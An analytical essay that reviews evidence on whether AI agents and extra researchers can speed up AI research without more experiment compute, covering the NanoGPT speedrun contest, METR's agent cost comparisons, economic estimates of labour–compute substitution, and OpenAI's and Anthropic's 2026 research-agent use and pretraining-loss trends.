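FlexAttention is a tool in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. It computes selected patterns of attention efficiently. The contributor mainly had to switch the code to use it.

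Brunborg's method retrieves hints based on n-grams (short sequences of tokens) and gives them to the model. It made training 6.0 times as fast, while all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined made it 5.4 times as fast. The network presumably has less to learn when a lookup supplies part of the answer. A much larger model would learn common sequences anyway, so it might gain far less.

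Until that record, percentage gains had shrunk and then levelled off. Contestants made training nine times as fast in the first six months. From January 2025 to April 2026, no single record cut the time by more than 8%, but the average percentage gain stayed about the same.

### Savings in FLOP and savings in time

A record can come from needing fewer operations or from performing the same operations faster. Over the first 21 records, the training text fell from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of about 14, while the time fell by a factor of 15. Most of the early progress therefore seems to have come from needing fewer operations.

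Gundlach reached the same conclusion for the contest up to early 2026 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. He had AI tools estimate the training FLOP of each record from its documentation. Training became 31 times faster over that period. Only a factor of about 1.1 came from speedups that left the number of operations unchanged, so the remaining factor of about 28 came from using fewer FLOP. Karpathy's code was already fast in 2024, which left less to gain from engineering.

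Engineering may have contributed more before the contest. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training a GPT-2-level model on fixed hardware became 707 times faster between 2019 and 2026. It also reports that FLOP efficiency rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. That would leave a factor of about 17 to 26 for running operations faster, for instance by using 16-bit numbers. Gundlach's own comparison of the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 and 2024 leaves a factor of just over 2 for such engineering, but he warns that the prices and other inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

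The annual rate also depends on the starting date. Gundlach spreads the 28-fold saving over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.6-fold a year. Over the contest's 22 months, the rate would be about sixfold a year. The slower rate is a better measure of the field's progress, because many early records applied methods that other researchers had already published.

### Where the ideas came from

METR used an AI coding tool to help classify the 77 records by the origin and originality of their ideas. "Imported" ideas came directly from a paper or software library, "adapted" ones needed significant changes, and "invented" ones originated in the contest. The last column divides the credit on a logarithmic scale.

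| Origin | Gain in speed | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6 | 14% |

Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Even Muon drew on a theoretical paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse and on experiments from a similar contest in image recognition.

METR also rated most of the progress as fairly unoriginal. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, and deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed a further factor of about 1.5. One shallow change, lowering a cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15, cut training time by 5%. Such ratings are subjective, but the early contestants clearly benefited from research that others had already done, some of it on much larger models.

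Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents came from the companies Hiverge, Intology, Aster Lab and Dualverse AI, and METR rated none of their ideas as deep. Hiverge's record cut the time by about 1.2% and Intology's by 0.9%. Dualverse's agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since recent human records often made small improvements too. It is also unknown how many attempts failed or how much guidance people gave the agents.

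### What a 1% gain costs

In July 2026 METR estimated how much human work these gains had taken. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April. They estimated that six of those records had taken 142 hours and saved 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI model's estimates for all the records, adjusted to match the interviews, gave a similar figure. METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

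By this estimate, people had put in about $250,000 worth of work. The first 18 or so records took only $50,000 of it, about $200 for each 1% cut in training time, because so many of the ideas were imported. The later records took the other $200,000 and reduced the time by 57%, equivalent to about 84 successive cuts of 1%.

The effort needed for each 1% reduction in training time stayed roughly constant as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Contributors said ideas became harder to find, but their tools and intuition improved. METR doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range. The estimate leaves out the work behind published papers and much of the time people spent thinking and talking about ideas. One contributor put that time at about 500 hours over a year.

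Brunborg's record shows how uneven the returns can be. A sixfold gain equals about 178 successive cuts of 1%. At METR's rate, those cuts would have cost around $440,000, more than all the earlier human work METR counted.

Each of the two contributors had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, or roughly $300 per record. Their labour cost more than ten times as much. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But a full-size run in this contest takes 86 seconds on eight H100 GPUs, which costs about 65 cents at $3.44 an hour per GPU. Although contestants need many repeats to detect a small gain, they never have to predict the result of a huge run from a small one. Their experience is therefore poor evidence that frontier laboratories could manage with fewer experiments.

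### When agents stop being worth the money

METR used the cost of the human work to define an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value at smaller budgets, and people do at larger ones. The measure includes the cost of running both the AI model and its experiments.

METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 and five days each, with access to 32 H100s. The models started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. In earlier trials that started from a 2024 record, some models remembered later improvements, so METR did not use those results.

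Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, equivalent to one or two human contributions. For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought a roughly similar gain, so each extra dollar brought a smaller one. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

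| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". But GPT-5.5 studied where the time went and found a better way to load data. Other changes were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was almost at the target.

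Experiments accounted for 70–90% of most agents' spending, compared with less than a tenth for the two human contributors. METR attributes this partly to its own setup, which gave the agents constant access to many GPUs. Still, these agents were replacing human thought with experiments, the opposite of what a laboratory with abundant AI labour and few chips would need.

### Picking the low apples

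Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why agents might do well on a small budget and then stall. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents are cheaper but reach only the lowest. The share of apples left is

λ · e^(−h·H − a·A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−h·H)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, H and A are spending on people and on agents, and h and a are the rates at which each kind of spending finds apples. Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them at five times the human rate. The table gives spending in units of 1/h.

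| Spending | Apples left by people alone | Apples left by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 75% |
| 0.44 | 64% | 64% |
| 1 | 37% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 60% |

In this example the expenditure horizon is 0.44, and the best plan is to spend about the first 0.2 on agents and the rest on people. Running the same agent again adds little, because it looks for the same apples. After the agents stop, each dollar of human work removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as before. A new agent therefore speeds up progress only once, and lasting acceleration requires a series of agents that each reach higher than the last. The process sustains itself only if each doubling of the agents' ability leads to improvements that more than double the ability of the next generation.

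Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the model assumes progress depends only on effort and leaves out the compute needed for experiments. They roughly estimated that agents could contribute up to a week of professional work in one passage, and up to a month in another. METR's horizon of $3,300 equals only 22 hours of work at the same wage, although its starting point already included some work by agents.

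Newer agents seem to perform better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 AI models on a version of the contest limited to optimisers. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%. In earlier experiments with about 10,000 training runs, Prime Intellect found that agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

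### Has AI made discoveries more frequent?

If agents were already accelerating research, progress on public problems should have sped up. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the pace of discovery, especially around January 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. Reports for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, went from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, though METR found it harder to measure.

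Progress in optimisation had not clearly accelerated in any of seven series, including the NanoGPT contest and Stockfish. Stockfish had gained around 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and its developers credited AI with only one change, which made it 0.6% faster. METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling because AI systems had reportedly improved results on many such problems. METR suggests that people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, that AI may be better suited to that work, or that laboratories may be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret.

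Progress on the NanoGPT record, one of the seven series, has since sped up. The record fell by almost half in under five months between June and late October 2026, even before Brunborg's sixfold gain, whereas the previous halving took roughly nine months. Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

### What carries over to larger models

Muon is the clearest success at larger scale. Developers used it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion. Karpathy also credits the contest with many of the improvements in nanochat, his low-cost reproduction of GPT-2's performance (quoted in Willison, 2026).

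Other gains carry over less completely. Jordan scaled the October 2024 version of the code up to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's code. On the small model, the versions from that day were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as Karpathy's. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures the cost of matching a test score and the second measures the time to reach a set loss. Gundlach found similar but slightly smaller gains in a second track of the contest, which started from a model with 350 million parameters.

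Some record-setting methods probably work only at the contest's scale. Jordan expects the cap on output scores to be one of them. Prime Intellect is not convinced that speedrun methods in general would be useful in real training. Karpathy's original run used about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of what the largest training runs use.

The contest can also miss ideas that matter a lot in larger runs, because a method that helps only large models could not set a record. Chinchilla's rule, for example, saves little compute until training runs are far larger than Karpathy's. Gundlach finds no record-setting method whose benefit clearly grows with scale.

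## Frontier laboratories from 2014 to 2024: researchers against experiment compute

A full training run in the NanoGPT contest costs less than a dollar, so a lack of compute rarely stops entrants from testing an idea. Frontier laboratories spend up to billions of dollars a year on research compute. Their budgets and staff numbers are the most direct evidence so far on whether extra researchers can make up for fewer experiments.

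### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. For GPT-4.5, whose final run was the most expensive, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 GPUs running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Middle values give a cost of roughly $400 million. The $5 billion total is also uncertain. It combines $3 billion for training with an estimated $2 billion for research, and is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year had ended.

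Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, had better data on the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 models because they could count GPU-hours directly.

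| Developer | Total research compute | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| OLMo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Experiments used only part of the rest, because companies also use research compute to generate synthetic data and to train models that they never release. GPUs also tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so experiments' share of operations is probably smaller than their share of spending.

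Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can see what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and would be about 12% without that model.

Morrison and colleagues report that developing their earlier models took about as much compute as the final runs. Developing OLMo 3 took 4.6 times as much compute as its final runs, because the team had added several stages of training after pretraining, and each stage needed its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining but more than 90% for every later stage.

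These shares don't measure how easily researchers could replace experiments. A laboratory might spend heavily on experiments because it has no substitute for them, or because GPUs are cheap compared with the researchers whose time they save. To tell these cases apart, economists look at how spending changes when prices change.

### What changing prices can reveal

Whitfill and Wu used this method to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. They assume that a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the amount of research it wants to do. In that case:

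ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

E is experiment compute, L is the number of staff, w is the cost of employing one person and r is the price of a FLOP. If chips became ten times cheaper while pay stayed the same, a laboratory with σ = 0.5 would use about three times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute would fall relative to its spending on staff. With σ = 2, it would use 100 times as much compute per employee, and its spending would shift towards compute.

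The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all until 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. Each company is compared with itself over time, so a company that is always more productive than the others does not distort the estimates.

Few of the inputs come directly from company records:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Staff | Estimates of total headcount from PitchBook, a business database |
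| Pay | Financial statements for DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018; otherwise job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices for the GPUs each company probably used |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for the models each company released that year |
| Experiment compute | One-third of training compute |

The one-third figure comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied it to every company in every year and consider it the coarsest part of their data.

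### Substitutes or complements

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from these data. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and compute per employee grew even faster than its relative price fell. By this estimate, researchers and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not limit how far research effort could grow.

For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near full size instead of FLOP. The number available is proportional to E/T, where T is training compute. The price of each is proportional to r × T, because larger models need larger experiments. Putting these into the first equation gives:

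ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln(T)

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and frontier experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how one history can support both answers. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth, pay stays the same, and a laboratory increases its staff tenfold and both its training and experiment compute 1,000-fold. Compute per employee rises 100-fold after a tenfold change in relative prices, which implies that σ is 2.

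Compute can also be measured in frontier experiments. The laboratory can run as many as before but has ten times the staff, so the number per employee has fallen to a tenth. Each experiment costs 100 times as much, because it uses 1,000 times as many FLOPs at a tenth of the old price. A 100-fold price increase has reduced experiments per employee only tenfold, which implies that σ is 0.5. The laboratory kept paying for experiments despite the higher price, as it would if staff were a poor substitute for them.

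The table shows how the two estimates changed when Whitfill and Wu varied the data or the method. The standard errors in brackets include Whitfill and Wu's uncertainty about the data, except in the last row.

| Data or method | σ, counting FLOP | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
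| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The 95% ranges of the two main estimates, about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, do not overlap, so the choice of what to count matters more than the statistical error.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test. This is too generous for the fifth row, where the first estimate is below 1 and so implies a ceiling on research effort. But the ceiling would be very high, since unlimited labour could raise research effort about 300-fold at σ = 0.89 in the production function with equal weights.

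### The missing data on experiments

The second estimate has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu set experiment compute at one-third of training compute, so E/T, the number of frontier experiments, is the same in every observation. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate "badly wrong".

If E is always T/3, the left side of the second equation is ln(T) − ln(3) − ln(L). Training compute is also on the right side, so the regression can adjust the coefficient on training compute to cancel the ln(T) on the left, which leaves only headcount to explain. An estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, a 1% rise in relative pay went with about 0.1% more staff. The estimate contains no independent information about how many experiments the laboratories ran.

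The same assumption affects the first estimate, which really measures how training compute per employee changed with prices. A commenter on an earlier version of the study pointed out that the method implied OpenAI had spent about $30 million on research compute, when reports put the figure at $1 billion or more. Whitfill and Wu replied that even a large error would not change σ if it was constant over time, or at least unrelated to prices.

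That is correct, but the error probably changed. In the OLMo project, the ratio of development compute to final training compute rose from about 1 to 4.6 between model generations. If frontier laboratories also shifted towards experiments as chips became cheaper, the first estimate of σ is too low. The second estimate could be too high or too low.

When Whitfill and Wu posted the earlier version, they said they would choose the estimate based on frontier experiments if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the result. This is weak evidence, because they had calculated experiment compute from training compute, so adding training compute would probably have changed the result whichever measure was right.

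There is also a reason to doubt that σ is near zero. If it were, and the number of frontier experiments had stayed constant, the rapid growth in staff would have added nothing to research effort for a decade, and laboratories would have wasted most of their hiring. This conclusion would not follow if researchers became better at predicting large runs from small ones, because each unit of compute would then have supported more useful experiments.

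### Other problems with the estimates

Headcount includes people in sales, operations and product development. This does not bias the first estimate if researchers stayed a constant share of staff. If their share fell as companies began selling products, compute per researcher grew faster than compute per employee, and the estimate is too low.

Pay is also hard to interpret, because a laboratory may pay more after hiring better people, in which case the price of a given amount of research ability has risen less than the average salary. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equally skilled. They also assume that salary is always 40% of total pay, although a commenter noted that AI companies pay their staff mainly in shares, whose value has grown greatly.

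Excitement about AI could bring a laboratory more investment, which it would use to buy more chips and compete harder for researchers. Compute per employee and relative pay would then rise together, even if the laboratory were not replacing staff with compute. To reduce this problem, Whitfill and Wu predicted relative prices from the wages of skilled workers in each laboratory's area, which one AI company probably does not affect much. Their estimates barely changed. But local wages also rose over the period, and none of the estimates controls for changes that affected all four companies in the same year. Four companies growing during the same boom provide much less information than 27 unrelated observations would.

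Another commenter questioned whether laboratories choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its research 1.5 times as productive, while doubling its GPUs would make it only 1.18 times as productive. If so, a cost-minimising company would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. Whitfill replied by citing a report that OpenAI had spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7.

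The productivity figures are only guesses, but the reply accepted that the assumption might be wrong. Hiring very quickly is costly, and large customers may get discounts on chips. If a laboratory buys more compute because it can't find or train researchers fast enough, the first estimate overstates how easily it can substitute one for the other.

Another objection is that algorithmic progress makes experiments cheaper, as well as final training runs. If an experiment needs half as many operations as before, its price has fallen even if chips cost the same. Relative prices then changed more than the first estimate assumes, so the same growth in compute per employee implies a lower σ. Whitfill and Wu agreed that this would make their first estimate wrong. The second estimate would not change, because the saving applies equally to experiments and to the full-size runs they are measured against.

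Finally, σ may not be constant. The study averages over a decade in which laboratories grew from small research groups into large companies, and they have since grown far beyond the sizes it covers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Whitfill told commenters that if σ falls, research could accelerate for a while and then stall.

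### Why factories are a poor guide

Before this study, the debate relied mainly on Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in manufacturing is about 0.7. Applied to AI research with equal weights, that estimate would limit the gain from unlimited labour to a factor of five. The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes an example in which an elasticity of about 0.83 gives a ceiling of 32.

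Labour may replace compute more easily in AI research than it replaces machines in a factory, because extra researchers can make each experiment more informative even without more compute, while extra factory workers may have little to do without more machines. However, AI researchers may need ever larger experiments to test whether a new idea works, while a factory does not need ever larger machines to test a new process.

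Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, far more than machinery per worker is likely to have changed. An elasticity estimated from modest differences between factories may not hold over such a large range.

The manufacturing figure also conflicts with laboratories' spending, at least if FLOP are the right measure. At σ = 0.7, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute should halve the ratio of compute spending to pay. In Whitfill and Wu's data, that ratio rose instead. A value of 0.7 could still be right if laboratories need frontier experiments rather than FLOP, because frontier experiments became more expensive.

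### What AI researchers expect

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies suddenly replaced each employee, each as skilled as the original but thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900. In the scenario, compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the company has enough extra compute to run the copies.

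| Researcher | Normal progress, and how long it would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 |

Most of the researchers expected the time needed to run experiments to be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute. Small experiments had more to gain, because writing the code often takes longer than running them. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher said that training on human feedback, for example, might not improve GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3.

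The researchers disagreed most about how labour might replace compute. One estimated that running experiments at the smallest useful scale would speed up experimental work by 5%, while another estimated a tenfold speedup. For better allocation of staff and GPUs, the lowest estimate was a 5% speedup and the highest was 10 to 100 times.

In the production function, with equal weights and fixed experiment compute, 900 times the labour would multiply research effort by 2 at σ = 0.5, by 8 at σ = 0.8 and by 30 at σ = 1. If progress were proportional to research effort, speed-ups of 2 to 20 would correspond roughly to values of σ between 0.5 and 0.9. This range is well below the first estimate from company data and above the second.

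The comparison probably understates σ, because part of normal progress comes from growth in training compute, which the copies do not speed up in the scenario. A company's past spending also can't show how well faster thinking replaces experiments, because the company can hire more people but not people who think 30 times as fast. The evidence is also limited. Forethought found the five researchers through personal contacts, interviewed them in March 2024, and considers their views most representative of people who expect fast progress.

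### Testing the trade directly

In a 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. They propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the teams' progress. This would avoid the problems with wages and market prices, but it would be expensive. Using AI agents as the labour would cost less.

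The proposal that is easiest to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would show which input is scarcer now but would measure σ poorly. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by a factor of 1.33 at σ = 0.5, 1.41 at σ = 1 and 1.5 if the inputs are perfect substitutes. Few managers could estimate their progress precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the cases much better, though few managers have seen an increase close to that size.

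## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: AI-assisted research and faster pretraining gains

In 2026 AI agents began to do a large amount of research inside the companies that build them. Until then staff and compute had mostly grown together, so the sudden supply of AI labour makes it easier to see how well one can replace the other. Late in the year OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses, which let outsiders check whether progress had sped up. OpenAI's loss had begun to fall about seven times as fast as before, but this began before its researchers relied heavily on agents.

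### Research agents at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. The agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time until June, but by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday.

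OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) puts the median researcher's spending on AI models in October at $2,400 a day. That is twice the cost of an eight-hour day of human work at the $150 an hour METR assumed for NanoGPT contestants, though OpenAI presumably runs its own models for less than the list price.

The agents also improved. In October they completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

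These figures don't translate directly into human labour. An agent that watched a training run for eight hours would be counted as doing a full day's work. In the September data, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Automatic checks can also be too generous. METR's *Notes* (2026) describes a study in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

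OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, so the increase does not show that agents helped researchers learn more from the same number of GPUs.

An episode in August suggests that GPUs were scarce. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed GPUs, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had more experiments waiting than they could run, although the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

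The agents also need GPUs. In OpenAI's November figures, the share of research compute used to run coding models rose a hundredfold. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. As it grows, AI labour competes more with experiments for the same chips.

### Anthropic's merged code and benchmark scores

Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code into its shared codebase each day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

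Productivity rises less than code output because coding is only part of research. In a simple production function with an elasticity of 1, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by 8^s, where s is the weight of coding in research. That is a factor of 2 if s is a third and about 1.5 if s is a fifth. The gain would be smaller still with an elasticity below 1.

The volume of code is also a poor measure of research. Agents may write longer code than people for the same purpose, and researchers may ask for less important programs once code takes little effort to write. OpenAI similarly cautions that it is uncertain how the amount of code in its own figures relates to research progress.

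METR tried to measure progress more directly with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence.

The size of the acceleration depends on how one draws the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version, with a sudden jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived and then a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted the scores quite well.

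METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, but people may have contributed more than usual. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted, two mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the largest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, an analysis for Forethought, takes the doubling as evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson does not think it tests the more moderate view that a lack of compute would eventually limit progress to several times its present speed. Even the conclusion about the extreme view is uncertain, because METR's statement concerns training compute, not the compute used for experiments. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew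 faster than before, the doubling is only weak evidence of how well labour can replace experiments.

### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity) in November 2026, partly so that AI companies could base shared safety limits on it. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values.

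| Model or range | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out OpenAI's latest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR's range is 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

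Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been declining in earlier years while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

If a developer keeps the same method and multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, each increase removes the same percentage of the loss above the floor, so the yearly drops get smaller. Suppose the loss starts at 0.90, there is no floor, compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the exponent is 0.05, the value Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. The loss then falls by 0.065 in the first year and 0.060 in the second. Steady improvements in efficiency make each drop larger, but the drops still shrink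 over time.

The next table shows how much effective compute would have to grow in a year for a loss of 0.90 to fall at each of the two rates METR found. The exponents and floors are examples, because the true values for OpenAI's test are not public.

| Assumed scaling law | Growth needed for a drop of 0.022 | Growth needed for a drop of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.05, no floor | 1.6-fold | 45-fold |
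| Exponent 0.1, no floor | 1.3-fold | 6.7-fold |
| Exponent 0.1, floor of 0.4 | 1.6-fold | 42-fold |

The slow period is as surprising as the fast one. Frontier training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year, not counting better methods, yet OpenAI's loss fell as if effective compute had grown less than twofold. Over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the same three scaling laws imply that effective compute grew two- to fourfold a year on average, which is no faster than training compute alone usually grows. The record therefore looks more like a long delay followed by a recovery than like steady progress that suddenly became seven times faster.

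### Did AI agents cause the faster decline?

AI-assisted research is the explanation that matters most for forecasts, because it would mean that AI had already begun to speed up its own development. The timing is evidence against it as the cause of the initial change. The loss began to fall faster around February 2026, and OpenAI must have pretrained the first of these models before then. At that time, OpenAI's median researcher was only beginning to use agents, and the agents still ran for far fewer hours than the staff worked.

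Better pretraining methods also take time to show up in results; dprkay guesses three to six months. If so, the heavy use of agents since June would have affected models from about September. Agents could have contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, but probably not to the first improvements in the series.

METR's fit can't distinguish these periods because it uses a single slope for all the public models since February. If agents are now making a large difference, the loss should fall faster than this slope in 2027, unless larger or smaller training runs hide the effect. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to major advances in pretraining, possibly as soon as 2027.

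Anthropic's curve also gives little support to AI labour as the main cause. Its researchers used agents heavily too, but the change in its loss was less pronounced. A cause specific to OpenAI would explain this difference more easily, though differences in test data could also contribute.

### Larger runs and a backlog of ideas

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model. The loss then started to improve with GPT-5.3.

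GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. Part of the rapid decline therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached in early 2025. OpenAI's methods or data had improved greatly if GPT-5.5 needed far less compute than GPT-4.5, but barely if it needed as much.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong commenter, argues that METR should have treated a recovery from this stall as the default explanation. OpenAI had widely reported trouble scaling up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. gw suggests that OpenAI first solved its technical problems, then applied the improvements that people had found in the meantime, and finally used computing power that it had not been able to use for pretraining. By gw's estimate, five to six months separated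 Spud from the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2. The largest training runs take three to four months, so there was enough time for another one.

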